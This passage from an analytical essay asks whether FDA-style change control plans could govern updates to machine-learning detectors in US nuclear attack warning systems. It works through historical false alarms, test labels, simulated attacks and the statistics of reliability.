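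A warning detector can't be isolated in this way, because people have to rely on its output. Engineers could sensibly prevent it from sending anything to the computers that launch missiles, but a false report would still reach the officers who assess attacks, and might reach the President.

The ban on continuous delivery probably doesn't cover warning detectors, because the manual is about software that handles signals to and from weapons, while detectors provide information to people. This would explain how SciTec can offer to deliver improvements to FORGE continuously, even though software that arms a bomb must be independently checked first.

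If the Air Force applied the manual to a learned detector, a retrained version would probably count as new software even if no one had changed the code. The manual's definition of software includes external parameters and data files that affect how a weapon system operates, which seems to cover a model's learned parameters. The manual also bars software from modifying its own instructions. A model that kept learning in service might not break the letter of this rule, because it would be changing its parameters rather than its instructions, but it would soon differ from the version the Air Force had certified.

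Some of these details may be out of date. Safety Center staff were rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new edition later that year, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

### Who checks the people who approve changes?

The Space Force orders attack warning software from a contractor, decides whether to accept it and then operates it. Other commands have a say, but they too want better warning and answer to the same Secretary of Defense. The FDA, by contrast, does not build, buy or use the devices it reviews, so a manufacturer has to convince people who gain nothing from the product and can keep it off the market.

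For nuclear weapons, the Air Force separates developing software from checking it to some extent. In its software manual, it defends independent verification by pointing out that aviation and civil nuclear power require it too. But those industries also have a regulator outside the company, whereas the Air Force's independent verification organisation and Safety Center both work within the military's own certification process.

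There are good reasons to keep approval inside the military. The people who run the sensors understand them best, and much of the data needed to judge an update is secret. A civilian regulator would need access to that data and would take years to build similar expertise. It might also be slow to approve an urgent repair.

Outsiders examine the warning system, but usually late and with less power than the FDA. GAO, for example, could publish criticism but had no power to stop anyone from using the system. In September 1978, more than a year before the false alert, it reported that NORAD's standard computers were inadequate and recommended freeing NORAD from the order to use them. In May 1981, after several false alerts, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still had not done so.

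The Pentagon's own inspector general can see classified material. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) examined whether the warning radars were in good enough physical condition to do their job. The report was secret and became public only through a Freedom of Information request.

In April 2026, Air Force Global Strike Command (2026) issued a public instruction on controlling and deploying the targeting and operational software of intercontinental missiles. For the equivalent rules on warning software, only the titles are publicly known.

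Medical devices and attack warning systems differ most in how much is disclosed about their performance. Public summaries of PCCPs have gaps, but a doctor can usually find out what kinds of change a plan allows. In Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, even the ten measures for judging regional missile warning are redacted, as Hayes notes. The public also does not know what tests the FORGE software passed before the Space Force accepted it. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a PCCP would be stricter or more lenient than the approval process it replaced.

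## What could an updated warning detector be tested on?

Under a PCCP, the developers of a warning detector would have to test each update on cases whose right answers they know. They have thousands of real cases for testing launch detection, with more arriving every day, but for attack assessment they have no real example of the attack that the system exists to detect. They can simulate one, but the test is then only as good as the simulation's assumptions about how an attack would look.

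### Launches on record

Engineers call the recorded answer for a case its label. In launch detection, the label might be "launch" or "not a launch". A test compares the label with the detector's output.

For decades, warning satellites have recorded events that could be labeled and used as test cases. In *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*, William Odom (1978) told President Carter's national security adviser that the satellites recorded American, Soviet and other launches almost every day. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, Whiting (2026), the general who heads the command, told the Senate that its sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches in 2025, or about 16 a day. That total covers radars as well as satellites, and no official figure for the satellites alone appears to be public. In July 2025, another general said the unit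 running the warning satellites and radars had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years, as Grim (2025) reported in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*.

Many of these launches come from wars. Everstine's *Spacecom* reports that Whiting's predecessor, General James Dickinson, said US forces had tracked more than 11,000 launches in Russia's war against Ukraine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* reports that Iran sent about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones towards Israel in April 2024. Iran launched nearly 200 missiles that October, and more than 500 during its 12-day war with Israel in 2025.

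The most reliable labels come from launches at US bases. On the evening of 19 May 2026, a Falcon 9 rocket carrying 24 satellites took off from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. Just over four hours later, the base launched an unarmed Minuteman III intercontinental missile, as Green-Lanchoney (2026) describes in *Vandenberg executes back-to-back space, ICBM launches as operations deputy marks final mission*. Engineers can find out the exact time, place and type of both launches, so they can check whether a new detector finds each one and distinguishes the space rocket from the missile. The two units that run the US military's space launch ranges supported 144 launches in 2024, according to the U.S. Space Force.

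Wars produce far more launches, but the labels for those launches are less independent of the detector. The figure of 6,000 leaves out any missile that every sensor missed, so nobody can calculate sensitivity from it. If engineers built a test set from the old detector's reports, and the new version found a launch that the old one missed, the test would count that improvement as a false alarm. The FDA addresses the same problem when it asks whether a manufacturer's reference standard and its model tend to make the same mistakes.

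Engineers can avoid this if they have a separate record of the launch, such as a radar track or the missile's impact site. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that US satellites detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War. Counting the missiles that landed could at least partly check that claim.

A detector also has to be right about things that aren't launches, and these are plentiful too. The Defense Support Program satellites picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, as Albon notes. From January 1979 to June 1980, US command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, nearly seven a day. Hart and Goldwater attribute all of them to something physical that the sensors picked up or to a change in the sensors' set-up. The command posts held another 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. The events behind those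 147 would be especially useful in a test, because a detector that can ignore a forest fire may still mistake something more like a missile for one. The early data don't include false alarms caused by faulty computers or communication lines, because nobody kept records of these until June 1980.

Old recordings also lose some of their value. The system can match a heat signature only to missiles already launched within view of its sensors. Whiting describes several newer weapons, including the DF-61, an intercontinental missile that China unveiled in September 2025. Engineers have to estimate a new missile's signature until they record a launch. They also can't assume that data from a retired satellite will look like data from its replacement, although the labels on the old data remain correct. Both gaps shrink as new sensors observe new launches. With these exceptions, launch detection probably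 meets the condition of known answers at least as well as many medical devices do.

### Which of the launches were attacks?

Sensors record heat, position and movement, but whether a launch is an attack depends on where the missile is meant to go and why someone launched it.

Engineers can test part of how well an updated detector identifies a missile's target. Once its motor stops, a ballistic missile follows a path that software can project to a landing area. According to *First Warning*, crews check each missile's trajectory, and a second experienced operator confirms where it seems to be going. Engineers can later compare the predicted landing area with the actual one. But people the attacker wasn't aiming at may also be in the predicted path. In April 2024, US forces in the region were in the path of missiles that Iran had aimed at Israel.

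Detection of intent is harder to test because intent doesn't show up in the data. A Minuteman burns the same fuel on a test flight as it would in an attack.

Attack assessment has some real positive cases with almost certain labels, because Iran has attacked US forces several times. In 2025, it fired missiles at al-Udeid, a US base in Qatar. A US officer told the BBC for *'Sparring in space'* that her crews had known about this launch in advance, which is not the case for most launches. On 28 July 2026, Iran launched ballistic missiles in what the US military called an attempted surprise attack on its forces, according to CNA's *US military says intercepted missiles launched by Iran* (2026).

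They are also easy cases. When two countries are already exchanging fire, a missile flying from one towards the other's base is almost certainly an attack, and a very crude rule would classify it correctly. Officers who see a missile rise from a Russian submarine in peacetime face a much harder question. The Iranian cases also contain no information about how Russia or China might begin a nuclear war.

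No launch on record was a nuclear attack on the United States, so every launch has the same label, "not an attack". Engineers can use these launches to measure how often an updated detector would have raised a false alarm, but a detector that always answered "no attack" would score perfectly on them.

### Four alarms and their labels

Past alarms are valuable test cases because they misled either the software or the people interpreting it. The table gives the labels four of them would have in a training set.

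| Incident | What was there | What the system reported | Launch? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Hebo radar, October 1979 | Perhaps a rocket body falling from orbit | A submarine missile about to land off Oregon | Probably not | No |
| Soviet exercise, March 1980 | Submarine missiles on a training launch | Launches, one of which might reach North America | Yes | No |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Sunlight on high cloud | Five missiles coming from the United States | No | No |
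| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | A rocket for studying the northern lights | A flight resembling that of a US Trident missile | Yes | No |

The label for the alarm at Mount Hebo, a radar station in Oregon, depends on whom the engineers believe. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre put Odom on a conference call. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Odom (1979) wrote that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have brought in the Secretary of Defense. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

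Two days later, nobody knew what the radar had detected. *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) reported no evidence of a malfunction. A Soviet object falling out of orbit was a possible cause, but further investigation had made that look less probable, and the software was supposed to recognise such objects. Odom thought the cause might never be known. A year later, Hart and Goldwater stated without qualification that it had been a rocket body close to falling from orbit. Investigators may have learned more by then. A falling object was at least plausible, since another radar had reported one as a threat with high confidence a few weeks earlier.

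Engineers could safely label the Mount Hebo track "not an attack", but they would also want to record its cause. If they label it as space debris, they train the detector to dismiss similar tracks as debris, which would be a mistake if the track came from a radar fault that nobody found.

In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a memo on the Soviet exercise of March 1980, Odom (1980) wrote that launches from the Kuril Islands were not unusual, but that the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The US bomber force changed its readiness, and the President's airborne command post began to roll. Five minutes into the threat assessment conference, officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, and ended the call. Odom refers to two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater count four, so the public record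 is inconsistent even for a well-observed launch.

The label "not an attack" is correct for this case, but it is based on the landing point. When officers had to decide whether to convene the conference, their data could also have fitted the start of an attack. A detector trained on the first minutes of data with a label assigned afterwards may learn to be more confident than those minutes justify.

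The Soviet alarm of September 1983 is undisputedly labelled a false alarm, but no test set would have contained such a case beforehand. Soviet warning satellites looked at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The designers chose this view partly to avoid false alarms from clouds and snow. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected the most sunlight towards the satellite. Forden suggests this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before. If so, engineers could have tested an update on every recording the satellites had ever made, with every label correct, and still have missed the fault. The Soviet Union apparently dealt with the problem by launching satellites into a different orbit, which gave it a second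 angle on the missile fields.

One possible test case is the Norwegian rocket of January 1995, whose purpose was known before launch. Norwegian and American scientists were using it to study the northern lights, and Forden mentions a launch notification before the flight. To Russian radar operators, it looked like a Trident missile that might explode high above the Earth to blind their radars. Software that considered only the landing point might have dismissed the rocket because it was flying away from Russia, but a missile meant to blind radars doesn't have to land on its target. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his "nuclear football", the device he could use to consult his military advisers. Forden is fairly confident that it showed Yeltsin no attack, because Russia's satellites were still watching the US missile fields. The people who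 knew for certain what the rocket was had learned it from its owners, and no improvement to the radar software could have worked that out from the rocket's track.

### Simulated attacks

Developers without data from real attacks can simulate as many attacks as they want, from any ocean and at any time of day. The labels are certain because the developers specify which events are attacks. However, they can't be sure that a real attack would resemble the simulated ones.

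The Space Force already trains its crews on simulations, apparently with good results. After Iran's attack in April 2024, crews used the data to build new training scenarios. When Iran attacked again in October, they had better data and gave earlier warning, according to an officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*. Ayre (2026), in *Seconds Matter*, an official profile of a warning officer, reports that the officer's team cut its processing times by more than 38%. The Space Force had also changed its software and procedures between the two attacks, so it is hard to say how much the simulations contributed. But they had a sound basis, because they were modeled on a real barrage and a second one tested what the crews had learned, whereas nobody has been able to check a simulated nuclear attack against a real one.

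Engineers can check some parts of such a simulation by comparing a simulated motor's heat with recordings of real motors, and simulated cloud with real cloud. This makes simulation useful for testing launch detection, for instance to see how well a detector picks up a known missile in weather that nobody has yet recorded it in. But they can't check the attacker's plan, which includes how many missiles to launch, from where, in what order and at what targets. They have to rely on intelligence and judgement for that.

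Suppose the developers simulate 10,000 attacks, each with at least 200 missiles. They train a detector on 8,000 of them and test it on the other 2,000, and it recognises them all. They have followed the FDA's advice to keep test cases away from the people developing the model. Yet the detector may have learned only that a large number of missiles means an attack, and it might ignore an attack with three. The test can't reveal this, because every attack in it is large. Simulating another million attacks in the same way would measure more precisely how well the detector recognises large attacks, but it still wouldn't show whether the detector recognises small ones.

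The FDA advises taking test data from new sites so that a model can't pass by learning the habits of one hospital. For simulated attacks, the nearest equivalent would be a second simulator built by a separate team. This would help by exposing mistakes that only one team had made. But both teams would probably use the same intelligence about the enemy's plans, and if it was wrong, both simulators would be wrong in the same way. A medical manufacturer can also check that its test data are representative by comparing its test patients with the people doctors treat, but the developers of a simulator have no real nuclear attacks to compare with their simulated ones.

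People in the same country can hold different ideas of how an attack would begin. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983, had heard repeatedly that the United States would open with a massive strike. He dismissed the alarm partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. In the 1995 false alarm, Russian radar operators were worried about an attack that might begin with a single missile. A detector trained on Petrov's idea would have correctly dismissed both alarms, but it would also have dismissed a real attack of the kind the radar operators feared. Because neither alarm was a real attack, the two cases can't show which idea is better.

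A simulation can also be convincing because it matches what people expect. Wright (2015) reports in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that when simulated data reached NORAD's live displays in November 1979, officers saw just the kind of all-out attack they had practised for. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. If a detector passed a test on data like these, developers would learn that it could recognise the attack American planners had in mind, but not whether Soviet planners had the same one in mind.

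### Peacetime data and a crisis

Even the real data comes mostly from periods when nobody expected a nuclear war. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that there is little data from nuclear crises, and that an AI trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. She considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

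Her argument is stronger for attack assessment than for launch detection. A missile's motor gives off the same heat during a crisis as during a test. The satellites have also worked during recent wars. In April 2026, during the US war with Iran, Whiting said that American space systems were detecting Iranian launches quickly (Combs, 2026, *No one can hear you screen*).

The set of working sensors can change in wartime. Iran struck radars and satellite communications at US bases in five Gulf countries (Scanlon, 2026, *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*). By August, Whiting was saying publicly that Iran had hit key radars (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*). In 1980, Hart and Goldwater had worried that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. A detector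 trained on satellite and radar data together might then have to work from satellite data alone. Developers can test for this by removing the radar data from old recordings, and a modification protocol could require this test.

They have no such remedy when the meaning of a launch changes. Wright notes that some officers doubted the November 1979 warning from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. Within months, Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse. The same displays would probably have looked more believable then, though just as false. To find out how much a detector should allow for political tension, developers would need data from many launches during severe nuclear crises, including some attacks. An adversary might also disguise its preparations as a calm period.

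### Doctors disagree too

A defender of PCCPs for warning software could reply that medical software isn't tested against perfect answers either. Even in the Fibresolve test, a few diagnoses relied on specialists' judgement without surgical tissue to confirm it, and the FDA accepts some uncertainty of this kind. It might seem unfair to demand more certainty from the makers of a warning detector.

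A test set of thousands of launches is still worth using if one label is uncertain. The label for the Mount Hebo case is uncertain in much the same way as a disputed diagnosis. Engineers could leave the case out, or score the detector once with each possible cause and see whether the result changes.

When labels are uncertain, people can also calculate how much the uncertainty might affect the results. Suppose specialists say that 100 patients have a disease, and the software flags 90 of them. Its sensitivity appears to be 90%. Now suppose the specialists were wrong about five of the 100, but nobody knows which five. If the software flagged all five, it found 85 of the 95 real cases, or 89.5%. If it flagged none of them, it found 90 of 95, or 94.7%. The wrong labels make the result less precise, but it is still useful. The manufacturer can narrow the range by asking more specialists, examining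 tissue or waiting to see how the illness develops. It could use the same methods to look for patients whom the specialists had wrongly called healthy, which it would also have to do.

None of this helps when there are no cases to label. With no attacks in the test, the sensitivity of an attack detector could be anything from 0% to 100%. A panel of generals could judge whether simulated attacks were realistic, which might weed out absurd scenarios, but the generals would have no way to learn how often they agreed and were wrong. Lung specialists can learn this over many patients, because a tissue sample can show when a diagnosis they agreed on was wrong.

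## How much can be proved with no attacks on record?

The medical scheme's second condition is enough positive cases to show that an update has not lost too much sensitivity. The developers of a warning detector would also need enough time on watch to show that it rarely raises a false alarm. Standard formulas give the number of cases and the amount of time needed. Launch detection can probably meet both requirements, but attack assessment would need hundreds of nuclear attacks to test its sensitivity and centuries without an attack to test its false alarm rate.

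### How many positives a comparison needs

Suppose the current detector finds 95% of real events, and the plan has a non-inferiority margin of two percentage points. The developers accept a 2.5% chance of passing an update that has really lost two points. They also want an 80% chance of passing an update that is just as good as the current version, because a test that rejects most good updates is not much use. Min, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China*, give a formula for this kind of comparison. For two equally good versions, it becomes:

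n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here n is the number of known positives for each version, p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, and d is the margin. The 7.85 comes from the two error rates. On a bell curve, a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing an update corresponds to 1.96 standard errors, and an 80% chance of passing a good one corresponds to 0.842. The square of their sum is 7.85. If both sensitivities are 0.95 and the margin is 0.02, n is 7.85 × 0.095 ÷ 0.0004, which is about 1,860 positives for each version, or about 3,700 in all.

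The formula divides by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. At this sensitivity, a ten-point margin like Fibresolve's would require 75 positives per version. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* gives a difference in proportions for 58 trials, and their median margin of eight points would require about 117. But an eight-point loss would raise the misses of a detector with 95% sensitivity from five events in a hundred to 13. The developers would also need fewer cases if the update were an improvement, as *Through the looking glass* explains for trials in general. If the update's true sensitivity were 96%, about 750 per version would be enough.

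They can save more by running both versions on the same recordings, as IMVARIA did with its patients. Only the events on which the two versions disagree then affect the comparison, so the formula no longer has to allow for one version getting harder cases by chance. If the versions are equally good, the share of positives on which they disagree replaces the expression in square brackets.

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) gives a range for the share of positives on which two tests disagree. For two tests with 95% sensitivity, the upper limit is 9.5%, reached when their errors are unrelated. At that limit, the developers still need 1,860 events, but they can use the same events for both versions. A retrained detector is likely to repeat many of its predecessor's mistakes, and if the two disagree on only 2% of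 positives, about 390 events are enough. This design can require an extra test for each patient in medicine, but engineers can replay a recorded launch as often as they like.

US sensors tracked more than 6,000 launches in 2025, and at that rate they would record 1,860 in about four months. Engineers would still need labels that don't depend on the old detector, and enough launches of each type they want the guarantee to cover. An update could do well on thousands of short-range missiles in the Middle East and still be much worse than the old detector at detecting missiles launched from submarines.

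Attack assessment has no real nuclear attacks on which two versions of a detector could disagree. Even a first case would add little. If a detector recognised the only attack on record, its developers could say with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity was above 5%, because a detector that recognises one attack in twenty has a 5% chance of recognising the first. To show a sensitivity above 90% with the same confidence, it would have to recognise 29 attacks without missing any. Simulations can supply that many attacks, but the result then depends on how closely they resemble a real one.

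### Three hundred quiet years

False attack verdicts are easier to study than missed attacks, because every day without an attack gives the detector a chance to report one wrongly. Surgeons have a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend what is often called the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can say only that the risk of death is probably below 1%.

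The 3 comes from finding the highest rate of false verdicts that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record. If false verdicts occur at random at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which equals 5% when r × T is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that false attack verdicts occur less than once a century (r = 0.01) would therefore take about 300 years without one.

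No warning system is nearly that old. The Defense Support Program dated from 1970, and if a single detector had run ever since without a false attack verdict, those 56 years would rule out only rates above about one false verdict every 19 years. Software also changes much more often, and SciTec's schedule averages about one major delivery every six months. Six months without a false attack verdict would show, with 95% confidence, that a new version produces fewer than six a year.

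Developers can test each new version by replaying old recordings through it much faster than real time. But the recordings cover only a few decades, and some come from sensors that no longer exist. Running more copies of a warning detector doesn't help much either, because they all analyze the same satellite data, with the same clouds. By contrast, if 300 hospitals use the same patient monitor for a year, the manufacturer gets 300 years of experience with different patients.

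### Can other evidence shorten the wait?

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have argued about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours of operation would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. One false attack verdict per century, or one in nearly 900,000 hours, is only "moderate reliability" on their scale. An aircraft manufacturer might demonstrate that level with a large fleet, but each country has only one warning system to observe.

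Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how long an observer with no earlier opinion about a system should expect a perfect record to last. After t years without a failure, the chance of going at least another s years is t ÷ (t + s). A detector with 56 failure-free years behind it would have an even chance of 56 more. One with six failure-free months would have about a 5% chance of another ten years.

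Anyone who wants more confidence than this needs a good reason to trust the software before the test begins. One possible reason is the developer's record. If the developer's first four updates all succeeded, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the fifth a five in six chance of success. That is far too low for a warning system. They also point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, so good performance before an update is only weak evidence of good performance afterward.

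Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. They said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. But they thought their basic message still held, because longer simulations make it more important to know whether the simulator and its answers are right. Nobody can check whether a simulator of attack assessment, or the answers it gives, are right.

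*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a method that gives partial credit for experience gained before a change. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now has to drive in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, then under the example's other assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper compares the underlying idea to the FDA's "substantial equivalence".

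At the same rate, a century without false verdicts from an old warning detector would count as about 12 years for the new one. Even that may be too generous, because the rate comes from an example in which the conditions change but the software stays the same. The paper leaves software updates for future work.

The calculations so far also treat each quiet day as an independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022) say in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because unreliable software may pass a long series of similar tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results showing that even small departures from independence can matter. The Soviet satellites may have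 been an example. If September 1983 was the first time the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that could cause a false alarm, the earlier quiet days were alike in that none of them tested the system under that condition.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, continued testing without a failure can eventually lower confidence in the software. The exception is software so simple that it may have no faults, such as some reactor protection systems. It's hard to argue that a learned detector with a vast number of parameters may be free of faults.

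If an attack detector gave the correct verdict every day for 50 years without an attack, its record would show that it avoids false alarms, but not that it would detect an attack. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records which don't separate false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions about reliability.

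### What an attack verdict would be worth

Officers who receive an attack verdict need to know how likely it is to be true. As with the rare cancer, this depends heavily on the base rate. Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with new evidence, gives the answer:

chance that the verdict is true = (attack rate × sensitivity) ÷ (attack rate × sensitivity + rate of false verdicts)

Nobody knows the real values, so this example uses one nuclear attack per 1,000 years, a sensitivity of 99% and one false attack verdict per decade. Over 10,000 years there would be ten attacks, and the detector would detect 9.9 of them on average. It would also give 1,000 false attack verdicts, so only about 1% of its attack verdicts would be true. The table shows what happens if only the rate of false verdicts changes.

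| Assumed rate of false attack verdicts | Chance that a verdict is true |
|---|---|
| One per 10 years | 1% |
| One per 20 years | 2% |
| One per 100 years | 9% |
| One per 1,000 years | 50% |

An update that halved false verdicts would be a big technical improvement, but 98% of attack verdicts would still be wrong. Raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% would barely change that percentage. For an attack verdict to be as likely true as false, false verdicts would have to be about as rare as attacks. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 3,000 years without a false verdict.

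A verdict with a 1% chance of being true is still important evidence. On the same assumptions, the chance of an attack beginning in any given half-hour is about one in 18 million, and the verdict raises it to 1%. That would justify waking people up and checking other sensors, but it would be a terrible basis for launching missiles.

The counts in Hart and Goldwater's report show how many alarms people had to sort through in practice.

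| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The four threat assessment conferences followed the Mount Hebo track, the simulated attack of November 1979, the Soviet exercise of March 1980 and the faulty chip that June. If such conferences continued at the same rate and attacks came once in 1,000 years, about one conference in 2,700 would concern a real attack. Eighteen months without a missile attack conference is weak evidence that such conferences are rare, because it rules out only rates above two a year. The full record was longer, though, since nobody had ever convened one.

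Other counts from the period also show many false indications at the first stage. The Center for Defense Information, cited in *Let's go No-LOW*, counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 to 1984. More than 5% of them, or about 130 a year, were serious enough to need a second look.

Because these alarms are so frequent, engineers can test how an update affects the early stages of warning. A formula like the one for sensitivity gives the number of years needed to show that a rate has fallen. If an update halved the rate of possible-threat conferences from its 1979 level of 78 a year, engineers could show the reduction, with the same error rates as before, after watching each version for about seven months. If the update instead halved false attack verdicts from one per decade to one per 20 years, they would have to watch each version for about 470 years, or perhaps about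 160 if both versions ran on the same data. So developers can often show that an update reduces minor alarms, but they can't assume that it reduces the rare and dangerous ones by the same proportion.

### The same verdict in a crisis

One attack per 1,000 years is an average over calm and dangerous times. During a severe crisis, officers might reasonably put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1%. The assumed detector has about a 0.2% chance of giving a false attack verdict in that week, so an attack verdict would be about 84% likely to be true. In the calm years, the same verdict, with the same software and data, was 1% likely to be true.

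The calculation assumes that false verdicts are no more frequent in a crisis than in peacetime. They might well be, because forces move around, people hold exercises and someone may damage the sensors. If false verdicts became ten times as frequent, the chance that the report was true would drop from 84% to 34%, and a test on peacetime recordings would not reveal the increase.

Officers therefore have to take the political situation into account, but only once. Suppose developers add diplomatic tension to the detector's inputs, and the detector itself now gives the 84% figure, which is odds of about five to one in favour of an attack. An officer who thinks the figure comes only from the sensors may then adjust it for the crisis. A 1% chance of attack in a week is about 520 times the calm-year figure, so the officer would multiply the odds by 520 and get about 2,700 to one. The officer would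 be almost certain of an attack because the crisis had been counted twice.

Adding political tension as an input could improve the detector's score on every test, but it would also change what the output means, so officers would have to interpret it differently. The change might look like adding a patient's age to a medical model, which a PCCP can allow.

People can make the same mistake with sensor data. In 1980, the warning satellites and the coastal radars for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts. One of these, NORAD, also sent its own analysis of the data to the other three, so officers there could compare two calculations. The comparison helped expose the false data in June 1980, but two matching calculations were still only one piece of evidence because both relied on the same sensors. After the June alerts, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command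 had instructions to compare the two under most conditions before alerting the bomber and tanker crews.

### When two sensors make the same mistake

Dual phenomenology can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the satellites falsely indicate an attack ten times a year and so do the radars. If officers require a radar indication within 30 minutes of the satellite one, and the errors are independent, only about one false satellite alarm in 1,750 will be falsely confirmed, or about one every 175 years. But requiring both indications also reduces sensitivity. If each kind of sensor detects 99% of attacks and their misses are also independent, together they confirm only 98%.

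If just one false satellite alarm in a hundred has a cause that also produces a false radar indication, this adds one double error every ten years, more than 17 times as many as chance alone would produce. The benefit of the second sensor therefore depends almost entirely on how often both sensors go wrong for the same reason.

Dual phenomenology, which means detecting launches with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, protects better against a false launch detection than against a wrong attack assessment. It doesn't help when both kinds of sensor correctly detect a harmless rocket and people or software mistake it for an attack, or when simulated data enter the system after the sensors, as in November 1979.

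Software engineers once hoped to get a similar benefit by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat the next.

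It is difficult to show by testing that errors are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, yet a 100-year test would most likely record no joint failures.

A learned model can weaken the independence between satellites and radar. In the older arrangement, each kind of sensor produces its own report and officers compare them. A data fusion model combines both kinds of data into a single verdict. Suppose a simple version scores each sensor from 0 to 10 and reports an attack when the total reaches 12. If the satellite's infrared signal scores 10, the radar needs to add only 2, which might be noise. The verdict then rests almost entirely on the infrared signal, even though the model uses both sensors.

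Retraining could unintentionally change how much weight the model gives each sensor. If the satellite data were more reliable in the training cases, the new version might give less weight to the radar. It could still match the old version on every recorded launch that both sensors detected clearly. The two versions would differ when one sensor was wrong and the model should have relied on the other.

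In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom found Chinese military research on using machine learning to combine data from several sensors. They warn that fusing the data can make it hard to trace a detection back to the sensor it came from. With little time to decide, operators may trust a single high-confidence result instead of asking whether two separate systems agree. Richter and Tom infer from this and other evidence that China probably lacks a firm requirement for such agreement, known as dual phenomenology, but they acknowledge that fusion alone doesn't prove it.

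Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, speed up detection and keep the system working if a sensor fails. Richter and Tom suggest that separate assessments for each type of sensor would be a sign that a country had kept the older safeguard, and a fused model could run alongside them in an advisory role. But even separate models may make the same mistakes. If engineers label radar tracks by checking them against satellite detections, the radar model may learn to repeat the satellites' errors.

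### Rare diseases

A manufacturer of software for a rare disease might object that medicine has the same shortage of positive cases, and some medical studies do include very few. Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, reanalysed a comparison of two scans for cancer that had returned or persisted after radiotherapy. Only 11 patients in the study had the cancer, and each scan found eight of them. Shan and colleagues used four statistical methods to test whether one scan was non-inferior to the other. At the usual 5% level, two methods showed non-inferiority and two did not.

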